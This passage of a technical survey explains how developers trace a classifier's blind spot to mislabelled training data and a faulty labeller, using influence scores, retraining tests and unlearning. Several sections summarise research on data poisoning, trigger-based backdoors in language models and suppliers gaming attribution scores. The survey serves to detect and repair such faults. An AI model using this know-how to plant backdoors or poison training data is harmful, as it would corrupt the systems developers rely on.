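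Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They added 50 biased examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a set of instructions and answers. The queries for each subject were ten questions that showed whether the model had become more negative about it. For Biden, f-INE placed over 60% of the biased examples in the top fifth of its ranking, while LESS placed 44% there and a random ranking would place 20%. The f-INE scores also varied 64% less between three training runs than the LESS scores did.

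The improvement came partly from detecting effects that averaging over checkpoints hides. One biased example was a story about Biden's childhood with only a few cynical remarks. LESS, which averages over checkpoints, scored it 0.04. f-INE scored it 2.64 and ranked it in the top 10%, because the story's gradients matched the query's unusually well at a few checkpoints. Even so, a reviewer using f-INE would have to read a fifth of the data to find 60% of the biased examples. In a test that used self-influence to find random wrong labels on handwritten digits, f-INE was only 0.05% better than TracIn.

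The definition also covers groups of examples, so a developer could in principle test all the labels from one labeller together. The language model experiment scored examples one at a time, so it does not show how well this would work.

### Using a concept as the query

Rankings can also favour training examples that merely resemble the query's wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, address this by measuring how strongly a concept is active inside the model. They represent the concept as a direction v, a list of numbers as long as the model's internal activations a at one layer. The measure is

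concept score = v · a

They then calculate ordinary influence functions, using the gradient of this score instead of the gradient of the loss. The method still runs the model on test examples, but it explains the concept rather than the exact words of the answer.

The researchers used four data sets, one each of opinions, code, medical advice and mathematics. Half the examples in each were harmful or wrong. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on each set, ranked the examples by how much they contributed to an "evil" or flattering personality, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained. Removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced these traits more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples sometimes made a model more "evil" than training on the whole mixed set, so a small part of the data had caused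 much of the behaviour.

Two versions need less compute and don't use gradients. The simplest, the vector filter, scores a training example by how strongly its text activates the concept. The projection difference subtracts the activation for the model's own answer from that score, to measure what the example adds to the model's existing behaviour.

| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
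| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Ordinary influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

These times leave out computing the inverse Hessian, which the gradient methods also need. On a real set of assistant conversations, the vector filter gave the best balance of safety and ability. A model trained on the safest 5% of the data scored the same on instruction following as one trained on the full set, and its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of about 2.3. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, probably because a wrong sum does not look evil, even if training on many of them changes a model's character.

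A more basic limitation of the vector filter, for a classifier, is that its score depends on the text of the message and not on the label. A correctly labelled message and a mislabelled one with the same wording therefore get the same score. The filter could help a developer collect training messages on a suspected subject, but finding the harmful labels among them requires a method that uses the labels. Concept Influence uses them through the gradient of each example's loss.

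Kowal and colleagues also added up the influence of examples grouped by similar meaning. For a model that had answered a question about revenge with violent advice, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole groups chosen this way also reduced the "evil" trait more. Such groups could help a developer who has no existing list of subjects. But the developer first needs a direction that represents the failure, and a blind spot may not correspond to a single concept.

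### Poison Forensics

Security researchers had studied a similar problem in 2021. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, asked which training examples had caused one observed misclassification. They reasoned that poisoning works through a group of examples, so scoring examples separately would miss much of its effect. Their method removes innocent groups until only the suspects remain:

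1. Describe each training example by a gradient that estimates how the model would change if it forgot that example.
2. Split the examples into two groups with similar gradients.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one group by training it to give equal probability to every class on that group, while keeping its behaviour on the rest.
4. Check whether the copy has become less confident in the observed wrong answer. If it has not, treat the group as innocent and drop it.
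5. Repeat until no remaining group can be dropped.

In a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, the loss on the wrong answer was 0.09. Forgetting an innocent group lowered it to 0.02, and forgetting a poisoned group raised it to 6.91. With such a large gap, a yes-or-no decision was enough to remove innocent groups.

Shan and colleagues tested their tracing method against six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, using 1,000 observed failures for each combination of attack and dataset. At least 98.4% of the examples the method identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures for the CIFAR-10 backdoor. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the influence function computation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

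A developer should expect much worse results when tracing an unintentional blind spot. In the attacks with wrong labels, 10% of the training data was poisoned, and the poisoned examples formed clearly separate groups. Messages on one subject might not separate as clearly from the rest. Shan and colleagues also proposed combining the result with records of where the data came from, to identify an unreliable vendor or a breached server.

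Later work applied the same idea to other systems. *TracLLM* (2025) traces a language model's wrong answer to texts in its input, and *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) looks for the responsible characters in the documents a model retrieved. Neither helps when the fault is in the training labels. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a paper on code-completion models, points out that forensic methods for jointly trained models usually assume the gradients were saved during training, and that developers of code models do not save them.

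### Totals by source

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to addressing which labeller is responsible. It covers models that several organisations train together without showing one another their data. When such a model makes a suspicious error, investigators want to know which organisation supplied the bad data, but privacy rules prevent them from reading individual examples.

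Poison Forensics and similar methods work poorly if two organisations hold copies of the same bad data. If the model forgets one organisation's data, the other copy remains, so the error persists and both organisations appear innocent. Gradient scores avoid this problem because an example's score, for a given set of weights, doesn't depend on how many copies exist.

UTrace compares the direction of each example's gradient with that of the observed error at several checkpoints. Averaging all of an organisation's scores would hide a small amount of bad data, so it averages only the k highest:

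organisation's score = (sum of its k highest example scores) / k

A value of 32 worked well for several attacks on CIFAR-10. Values below 16 could miss the bad examples, and very large values let harmless examples dominate.

In one attack, which closely resembled a blind spot, between one and four of ten organisations supplied wrong labels for a particular subgroup of images. The table shows how many of these organisations each method flagged, using a cut-off intended to flag innocent organisations only 0.1% of the time.

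| Guilty organisations | Accused by UTrace | Accused by a method based on forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 92% |
| 2 | 63% | 55% |
| 3 | 47% | 20% |
| 4 | 24% | 2% |

When one organisation supplied the bad labels, the forgetting method did better, but it almost stopped working when four did. UTrace was much more reliable at ranking labellers than at flagging the bad ones, and its rankings had an average precision above 0.98 in every row. A developer deciding which labeller to review first needs only the ranking, and a mistaken review does far less harm than a false accusation.

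### The 450 labels, traced to a labeller

The 100,000 messages can illustrate how totals by source might work. The scores are the influence-function estimates calculated by hand earlier, and the other figures are invented. Labels with negative scores push the student towards missing the query.

Suppose three labellers supplied the labels, and labeller A handled a forum where the affected subject was popular. It received 900 of the 1,000 messages on the subject and marked them all harmless, although 450 were harmful. Labellers B and C correctly labelled the other 50 harmful messages on the subject.

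Each wrong label has a score of −0.0019. Suppose also that approximation errors and differences between training runs add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score. The 1,000 most negative scores would then include only about seven of the 450 wrong labels. A random sample of 1,000 would include 4.5 on average, so a reviewer reading from the top of the ranking would learn almost nothing.

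Adding scores helps because their random errors partly cancel. The sum of m scores has a random error of about 0.01 × √m, while the effect of the wrong labels grows in proportion to the number of wrong labels.

| | Labeller A | Labeller B | Labeller C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 30,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Harmful messages on the subject, mislabelled | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful messages on the subject, correct | 0 | 30 | 20 |
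| Total score, all messages | −0.88 | +0.53 | +0.35 |
| Random error of that total | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| Total score, messages on the subject | −0.90 | +0.50 | +0.34 |
| Random error of that total | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The developer can identify the labeller from the total scores on the affected subject, but not from the totals over all messages, where the random errors are larger than the differences. On the affected subject, labeller A's total is three standard deviations below zero, while B's and C's are at least five above it. A does not stand out merely because it labelled more messages on the subject, since the averages per message are about −0.001 for A and +0.008 for B and C. The developer should therefore total each labeller's scores within each slice.

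A developer who has confirmed failures on this subject already knows which part of the data to examine. One who instead searched 100 subjects and three labellers would have 300 totals, and there would be about a one-in-three chance that noise alone put at least one of them three standard deviations below zero. Either way, reviewing a few labels would show whether they are at fault. Half of A's "harmless" labels on the subject are wrong, so five chosen at random would include at least one error about 97% of the time.

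The developer can then divide A's 900 messages by version or date. If all the errors came from A's newest version, the total for that version should be clearly negative. The total for the older version should be close to zero, because it would have labelled only harmless messages on the subject, and correct labels on those have scores near zero. Totals for smaller groups are less certain. If the errors were spread evenly over time, half of the 900 messages would have a total of −0.45 with a random error of 0.21, which is only about two standard deviations from zero.

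The choice of score also affects which labeller looks responsible. Suppose labeller B had mislabelled 200 ordinary harmful messages at random. In the hand calculation, each of these isolated errors has a gradient product of −0.855, compared with −0.18 for one of A's wrong labels on the subject. Averaging each labeller's 32 most negative products would make B look responsible. Comparing only the directions of the gradients gives −1 for A's errors and −0.71 for B's, which correctly points to A. Rose and colleagues had a related problem with film reviews. A shortlist based on gradient products missed the relevant poisoned examples, so they compared the gradient directions for all the examples instead.

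Real scores would probably cancel less neatly than this illustration assumes. Messages on the same subject have similar gradients, so an approximation error that affects one is likely to affect many in the same direction, and adding up the scores would not remove it. Averaging scores over several training runs reduces the error that comes from randomness in training. To estimate the remaining error, the developer could calculate the same totals for subjects on which reviewers have found no blind spot and see how far from zero they usually fall.

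## Checking that the attribution is right

A convincing ranking can still point to the wrong labels. The most reliable check is to change the suspected labels, retrain the student and compare the result with a control.

### Features that accompany the fault

An example can score highly because it resembles the query in a way unrelated to the failure. In the logistic regression worked out by hand above, comparing only gradient directions gives a correctly labelled harmless message on the affected subject a score of −0.71, the same as an isolated wrong label. The message's influence-function estimate is only −0.0001. It shares the query's subject, and dividing by the length of its gradient hides how little it affects the student.

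*Under the Influence* tested how often influence functions rank such examples highly in language models. The researchers chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and removed the training sentences that contained it. They trained one model on all the text and another, from the same starting weights, on the reduced text. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong, since the full model had presumably learned those answers from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence functions found those sentences, what else ranked highly, and which Hessian approximation worked best. The table shows the best result for each property, using models trained on about five billion tokens.

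| Property | Share of the top ten sentences that had it |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words like "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, general text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". With K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, 66% of the top ten Wikipedia sentences for facts that link two names, such as Paris and France, contained only one of the names. K-FAC was the most consistent approximation overall, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. The study used one training run per model and scored only a sample of the text.

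Averages were more reliable than individual rankings. In most settings, sentences with the property scored higher on average than the rest, which supports adding up scores by source. A keyword search is also a useful baseline, since it found the "himself" and "herself" sentences perfectly while the best attribution method reached only 30%. Attribution scores are useful only if they turn up more wrong labels than a search for the subject does.

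The researchers also ranked sentences by how much more they supported the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect one. Without this comparison, the ranking was poor for some constructions. A developer could similarly subtract the scores for a harmful message that the student catches from those for one it misses. But the subtraction picks out whatever differs between the two messages. If only the subject differs, the comparison of gradient directions gives −0.29 for a mislabelled slice message and −0.71 for a correctly labelled harmless one, so the correct labels look worse.

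### Methods that disagree

Attribution methods often rank the same examples differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models, scoring 1,000 documents for each. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) or shared words. Rankings based on gradients were almost uncorrelated with those based on embeddings.

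The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only for pairs of methods that used the same kind of information. Even that accuracy may overstate agreement, because the test fits a new weight for each query and the weight can be negative, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would get a perfect score.

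Agreement between two gradient methods is only weak evidence that an attribution is right. If a gradient method and a text-similarity method disagree, a developer can't tell from that alone which is wrong. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make, so a developer investigating a supplier should choose the method before seeing any scores. Their study covered only text generation, and they say classifiers may behave differently.

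A method can also be inaccurate by its own standard. Deng and colleagues studied methods that follow the training run. They left an example out of one training step, repeated the rest of the run and measured the change in the model's loss. The table shows how well the methods' rankings of examples correlated with the measured effects (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation). They trained all the models with AdamW.

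| Model | Learning rate | Scores assuming plain gradient descent | Scores corrected for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every case, but at high learning rates even the corrected scores could be almost useless. Errors also build up over the training steps that follow an example, so scores for labels used early are the least reliable. Deng and colleagues derive a way to estimate each score's error without retraining. In small image networks, the correlation between the estimated and actual errors was 0.83 to 0.89. A developer could use these estimates to set aside the least reliable scores.

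Their guidelines are for choosing training data, but the advice to match the formula to the optimiser applies equally when tracing faults. They also recommend looking only a limited number of steps ahead, and further ahead when the learning rate is low. In one test, the best distance was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

Small changes to the training data can also reorder the scores. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) calculated which pairs of examples would keep their order under any sufficiently small change. For TRAK on CIFAR-10, the method guaranteed the order of 68.7% of pairs, compared with none under the usual measure of distance. The guarantee covers only stability, so a wrong ranking could still pass.

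### When only the final model is available

A developer who downloads a finished student model may have its training data but no checkpoints. For this case, Wei and colleagues check attributions against the further training described earlier, done with and without the example. They subtract one result from the other because further training usually changes a model even when the data stays the same.

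They compared eight quicker methods with this standard. Simple gradient products often matched it closely after a little further training, but less closely as training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never matched it as well as gradient products did at their best. On CIFAR-10 images and film reviews, every method matched it poorly. A developer who relies only on scores from the final model therefore has good reason to run the further training, at least for a suspected group of labels.

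Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, later replaced the missing model with substitutes trained on the same data and calculated TRAK scores from them. They retrained the original design on 50 random subsets of the data and checked how well the scores predicted the resulting outputs. For ResNet-9, a small image network, the correlation was 0.32 with a substitute of the same design and 0.28 with one a quarter of the size. It was only 0.10 with the larger ResNet-18, whose design differs more. Training the substitute to imitate the original model's outputs made little difference.

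In one of their results, for the language model GPT-2, scores from the model before fine-tuning did slightly better (0.18) than scores from the fine-tuned model (0.16), even though the former cannot reflect anything learned from the fine-tuning data. This suggests caution in using a substitute, which can help find examples that would probably affect any similar student but cannot show what happened in one particular student.

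### When the supplier is a suspect

A supplier can manipulate the data used to calculate the scores. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, studied a scheme that pays suppliers for the most influential examples. By making small changes to its own data, a dishonest supplier raised its share of the credit to between 185% and 644% of the original level, in the largest case from about 1% to 6.3%. Random changes of the same size had much less effect. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, manipulated a related score in image classifiers. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that research on attribution still rarely considers dishonest participants.

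Wang and colleagues tested whether a supplier could gain credit, but didn't test whether it could escape blame. Even so, a developer should not clear a suspected labeller or data supplier just because its scores look harmless. A high score does not prove guilt either, since other suppliers' manipulated data can change the ranking. The retraining test below is harder to manipulate because it measures the student's behaviour on reference labels that the supplier does not control.

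### Why heat maps are no substitute

A heat map shows which parts of an input most affected a model's output. It is quick to produce but gives little evidence about whether the training labels were right. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier of birds and dogs after switching 10% of the labels. For individual training images, they compared this model's heat map with one from a model that had learned the correct label. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.73 to 0.99 for every heat-map method they tried.

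The researchers also asked 54 people whether they would recommend selling various models. The participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

Heat maps were better at showing that a model relied on the background. When every bird in the training data appeared against sky and every dog against bamboo, the maps highlighted the background. A developer could use them to guess what defines a slice. But even when the maps highlighted the background, participants were unsure whether to reject the model. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) also notes that heat maps can change when a model is retrained with a different random seed.

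### The retraining test

The decisive question is whether changing the suspected labels restores recall on the slice by more than the same treatment of other labels there. The test has five steps:

1. Set aside reference messages from the slice, both harmful and harmless, that the developer did not use as queries.
2. Retrain the student on the original data with several random seeds to see how much recall varies by chance.
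3. Remove or correct the suspected examples and retrain with the same seeds.
4. As a control, remove or check and correct equally many random examples from the same slice, then retrain. Draw a new random set for each seed.
5. Compare recall on the slice, the student's average probability of "harmful" for harmful messages there, and its false alarms on harmless ones.

At ten minutes per run, five seeds for each of the three data sets would take two and a half hours. A single run of each would prove little. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing one example can greatly widen the spread of results while hardly moving the average, so the developer should look at every run, not just the average. If the students differed only because of their seeds, all five treated students would beat all five controls once in 252 times, or once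 in 20 with three of each.

The control must come from the same slice because, even if attribution had merely found messages on the subject, removing them could restore recall. In Plumb and colleagues' tests, leaving a slice out of training did not significantly lower recall on it. A control drawn from all 100,000 messages would not reveal such an effect, since 450 random messages would include only four or five from the slice.

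Published experiments use similar controls. According to *Under the Influence*, Dai and colleagues found that removing the most influential sentences lowered a model's grammatical accuracy more than removing the same number at random. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) reports that removing highly ranked examples changed image generators more, and more consistently, than removing random ones.

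The idealised student shows what to expect for the 450 wrong labels. The random sets come from all 1,000 messages in the slice, and half of those messages are harmless.

| Change to the slice | Harmful messages still mislabelled | Student's probability of "harmful" | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 of 500 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Remove all 450 wrong labels | 0 of 50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Remove 450 random messages | about 248 of 275 | 0.10 | 0% |
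| Remove 300 of the wrong labels | 150 of 200 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Remove 300 random messages | 315 of 350 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Correct 250 of the wrong labels | 200 of 500 | 0.60 | 100% |
| Check and correct 250 random messages | about 338 of 500 | 0.32 | 0% |

Removal can fail even when attribution is right. Removing 300 of the wrong labels leaves recall at zero because the remaining 150 still outnumber the 50 correct ones. The effect is visible only in the probability, which rises from 0.10 to 0.25. Correcting labels is a more sensitive test because each correction removes a wrong label and adds a right one. Recall recovers after the 201 corrections calculated earlier, but only after 401 removals. Correcting too many labels makes the control succeed as well, since checking about 450 random slice messages is enough to restore recall.

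| Recall after changing the suspects | Recall in the control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays low | The suspects, as a group, were maintaining the blind spot |
| Rises | Rises about as much | Attribution found the subject but not the responsible labels |
| Stays low | Stays low | The suspects are wrong or too few, or the fault has another source |
| Falls | Stays about the same | The suspects were helping, perhaps because the query had the wrong reference label |

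A positive result does not show that every suspected label is wrong. In Koh and Liang's hospital case, the training examples that caused the error were correctly labelled, so people still need to review the suspects. Recall can also rise because the student has started to call everything on the subject harmful, which would show up as more false alarms. If most of the suspects are labelled "harmless", a second control should use only randomly chosen "harmless" messages from the slice.

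When recall stays low in both cases, the developer should look at the probabilities and try correcting the suspect examples instead of removing them. If nothing changes, the student may have had the blind spot before it saw these labels, for instance from the pretrained checkpoint that every run starts with, or it may have learned the same behaviour from other data. In *Under the Influence*, the Wikipedia model got about 660 of the tested facts right, and a model trained without the relevant sentences still got about 400 of those right.

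### Cheaper partial tests

If retraining on all the data would take too much compute, the developer can keep the whole slice and a random sample of everything else. With the slice's 1,000 messages and 10,000 others, each run would take about a ninth of the time. The averaging argument suggests that such a student would learn the same blind spot, but the developer has to confirm this before changing any labels. A positive result would show that the suspects can cause the blind spot in a similar student, but not that they caused it in the original.

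A smaller student of the same design is another option. Zhang and colleagues' results support using one to calculate scores, but their study did not use substitutes for removal tests. The smaller student must also have the blind spot to begin with, and a model that cannot recognise the subject will not copy the blind spot.

A developer who has only the finished student can train copies of it further on the original data, on the data with the suspects corrected, and on the data with the same number of random slice messages checked and corrected. Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 random orders but found that 10 or 20 gave most of the benefit. They also suggest adjusting only a small set of added weights to save computation. If recall rises most after correcting the suspects, the student is still sensitive to those labels. If it does not rise, the suspects may still have caused the blind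 spot, because a little further training may not be enough to undo it.

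## Repairing the student and the labeller

Once a retraining test has confirmed which labels maintain a blind spot, the developer can usually repair the student by correcting those labels and retraining it from its starting weights. Other repairs are useful when correct labels are scarce or retraining costs too much. If the labeller stays faulty, its next batch of labels can bring the blind spot back after any of these repairs.

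### Removing labels or correcting them

In the 100,000-message example, recall on the slice recovers after 401 removals or 201 corrections. This assumes that the student cannot tell the slice's 500 harmful messages apart and adopts the majority label, and that the reviewer makes no mistakes. With w wrong labels (here 450) and c correct ones (50), removing r of the wrong ones puts the correct labels in the majority when

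w − r < c, so r > w − c = 400

If the developer corrects r labels instead, the condition becomes

w − r < c + r, so r > (w − c)/2 = 200

Both figures also assume that every suspect is mislabelled, but attribution will flag some correctly labelled messages. If a share p of the suspects is mislabelled, removing m of them also removes (1 − p)m correct labels, so removal works only when m exceeds 400/(2p − 1). A reviewer who checks m suspects and changes only the wrong labels needs pm to exceed 200. The table applies these formulas to suspects drawn from the 500 harmful messages.

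| Share of suspects that are mislabelled | Suspects to remove | Suspects to check and correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 401 | 201 |
| 95% | 445 | 211 |
| 90% | no number is enough | 223 |

At 90%, the list is no better than a random choice, so removal leaves the proportions as they were.

These thresholds are minimums. Khan and Misri's model lost accuracy even when concentrated errors affected only 20% of the labels, so the developer should try to correct every wrong label. The simplest way is to relabel all 1,000 messages on the subject. At the TikTok study's crowdworker rate of 8 cents per label, one new label for each message would cost about $80. Attribution then only has to identify the subject, not each wrong label within it.

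If nobody can supply correct labels, removing the whole slice is safer than removing only the labels that look wrong, which can leave mostly wrong labels behind. The student may then judge the subject correctly from what it learned from the rest of the data, as in Plumb and colleagues' image tests. Adding new correct labels to outweigh the errors takes more work than correcting them. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, a loss that skips doubtful labels recovered little of the lost accuracy.

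### When some bad labels remain

Retraining without the bad data fully repairs a model only if the developer has found all or nearly all of that data. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* how the damage from undiscovered examples depends on their regularity, or how much they resemble one another. A leftover random error mostly affects the model's answer on that one example. A few leftover examples of a shared pattern can teach the model the whole pattern again, so retraining fails more suddenly for systematic errors than for random ones.

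In the 100,000-message example, the developer has to remove 401 of the 450 wrong labels, or 89%. Methods that edit a trained model also depend on finding most of the bad data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods get rapidly worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of it.

### Editing the trained model

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Researchers developed it largely to handle requests from people who want a company to delete their data, and later proposed it as a way to remove the effects of poisoned training data with less computation than retraining. A developer who can retrain a student in ten minutes has little reason to use it, but retraining a large language model takes far more time and computation.

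Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on a GPT-2 language model trained to judge film reviews. They poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data, then gave each method the exact set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the compute used in the original training.

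| Attack | Effect on the model | Test of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | misclassifies a few chosen images | these errors are as rare as in a model retrained without the poison |
| Backdoor | gives a planted answer to reviews containing a trigger | the same |
| Indiscriminate | loses accuracy on all images | accuracy matches that of a retrained model |
| Gaussian | no visible effect, but random noise added to the inputs leaves a trace in the weights | the trace has gone |

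No method removed all the kinds of poison, and success in one setting did not predict success in another. Continuing to train on the clean examples worked fairly well against the indiscriminate attack. With 1,250 poisoned images, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, while full retraining reached 89.2%. Continued training typically failed against the targeted and Gaussian attacks. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps on the poisoned examples, helped against those two attacks in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. Against the indiscriminate attack, it reduced accuracy to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

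A common check for unlearning uses the model's loss on an example to guess whether that example was in the training data. Most of the methods passed this check while traces of the Gaussian noise remained, so a developer should test for the fault itself.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, supported by experiments on simpler models. Poison moves a model's weights further than ordinary examples do, so a small compute budget may not be enough to move them back. Poison also moves the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so training on clean data does not reverse the change.

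The second explanation is less discouraging for a blind spot caused by wrong labels. Most of Pawelczyk and colleagues' attacks altered the inputs and kept the labels, whereas a faulty labeller leaves the inputs unchanged. The developer can train the student further on the same kind of input with the right labels, which should directly counteract the error.

### What later methods have achieved

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, tested both this kind of further training and a method of their own, CUTS, which needs none of the original training data. CUTS has three steps:

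1. Collect a small set of new examples and give them the suspected fault, such as the same trigger or the same kind of wrong label.
2. Train a copy of the model on them, which makes the fault worse, and record how the weights change.
3. Subtract a multiple of that change from the original model's weights.

The researchers trained CLIP, a large pretrained image model, on data in which some of the images in certain classes were labelled as one other class. They compared CUTS with ordinary further training on at most 1,000 correctly labelled images from the affected classes. The table shows accuracy when 40% of the labels were wrong.

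| Data | Faulty model | After CUTS | After training on correct labels | Model trained only on the correctly labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 95.5% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.5% | 82.2% | 82.8% | 89.4% |

A small number of correct labels from the affected classes repaired most of the damage. Backdoors showed the opposite result. Training on clean images left the attack success rate at or near 100%, because none of those images contained the trigger. CUTS nearly eliminated the backdoor with little loss of accuracy.

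The right label was still the most common one in these tests, which made them easier than a blind spot in which 90% of the labels are wrong. Pretraining also helped. In networks trained from scratch, CUTS recovered on average only 35% of the accuracy lost to wrong labels, and training on correct labels recovered 31%.

Two other methods address incomplete lists of bad data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) weakens the weights that matter most to the known poison. It reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with the method it builds on. Because Potion does poorly on irregular errors, Schoepf and colleagues designed REM to handle both regular and irregular ones. REM adds new neurons to the model, steers the effect of the bad data, including any that nobody has found, into those neurons, and then switches them off. They report that REM was the only method in their comparison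 to do well at every level of regularity and with anywhere from 10% to 100% of the bad data identified.

Results still depend on the details of the fault. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on CIFAR-10 with flipped labels, and one method preserved accuracy with 2,500 of them but not with 5,000.

An edit can also move a fault instead of removing it. Gradient ascent lowers the score of the planted answer, which raises the probability of the other classes. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, warn that the trigger may then produce a different wrong answer, and that the repair will appear to have worked because the original attack success rate falls. They instead train the model to give the same output for a text with and without the trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that other triggers can still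 activate a backdoor after a developer has trained the model against one. With only two classes, the student may instead label everything on the subject harmful, so the developer has to count false alarms as well as misses.

Editing is enough when retraining is impractical and the edited student passes the same tests that a retrained one would have to pass.

### Rewriting influential examples

Correcting a label keeps the example in the training set but changes what the student learns from it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared this kind of change with deletion in language models. They wanted the models to decline more questions that have no reliable answer. Using influence functions with 300 such questions as queries, they ranked 64,000 training examples by their estimated effect on this behaviour and selected the 1,600 at each end of the ranking.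 They then retrained each model after deleting one of these sets, doubling its weight, or replacing its responses with ones saying that the model could not answer.

Deletion and doubling had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting examples had a much larger effect, which generally grew with the number rewritten. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined.

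| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Opposing examples rewritten | Supporting examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 49.3% | 62.8% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 63.3% | 59.7% |

The models also refused more questions they should have answered. In Qwen3.5-2B, rewriting the opposing examples lowered precision, the share of refusals that were justified, from 74.6% to 63.8%. When the researchers applied the method to harmful requests, the largest gains in safety came with a sharp rise in refusals of harmless requests.

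Part of this drawback probably comes from the method, which inserted a refusal even when the question had an answer. A developer repairing a classifier should change only the labels a reviewer finds wrong. Rewriting still worked better than deletion, which fits the arithmetic for the slice, where each correction counts twice as much as a removal.

Removal can also fail because the behaviour did not come from the selected examples. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removed the 10% or 25% of 25,000 training examples that various methods ranked as most responsible for seven behaviours of a language model. For most of the behaviours, this worked no better than removing random examples. Refusal was the main exception. Many of the behaviours appeared even when the model trained only on coding problems, so Rosser and Lee suspect the model had acquired them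 before fine-tuning. A student can likewise get its blind spot from its starting checkpoint.

### Training on separate partitions and taking a vote

Partition-and-vote methods limit the damage in advance, without anyone needing to find the bad examples. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into k separate groups, using a fixed rule that assigns each example based only on the example itself. They train one classifier on each group and predict the class that gets the most votes.

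Adding or removing one training example changes only one group, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 51 classifiers vote on a message, 41 for "harmful" and 10 for "harmless". Each changed vote narrows the lead of 31 by two. After 15 changes the result is 26 to 25, and "harmful" still wins, so no attacker who adds or removes 15 or fewer examples can change the prediction. In general, the number of changes that a prediction can withstand is

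(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. It can never exceed k/2. Changing a label counts as removing one example and adding another, unless the rule for forming groups ignores labels.

A larger k allows a stronger guarantee but leaves each classifier with less data. Levine and Feizi reduce this problem when only the labels may be corrupted, by first learning features from all the inputs without their labels. The table shows how many changes at least half of the test images could withstand and still be classified correctly.

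| Data | What the attacker may change | Groups | Changes withstood | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | whole examples | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | whole examples | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | labels only | 50 | 25 | 90.9% |
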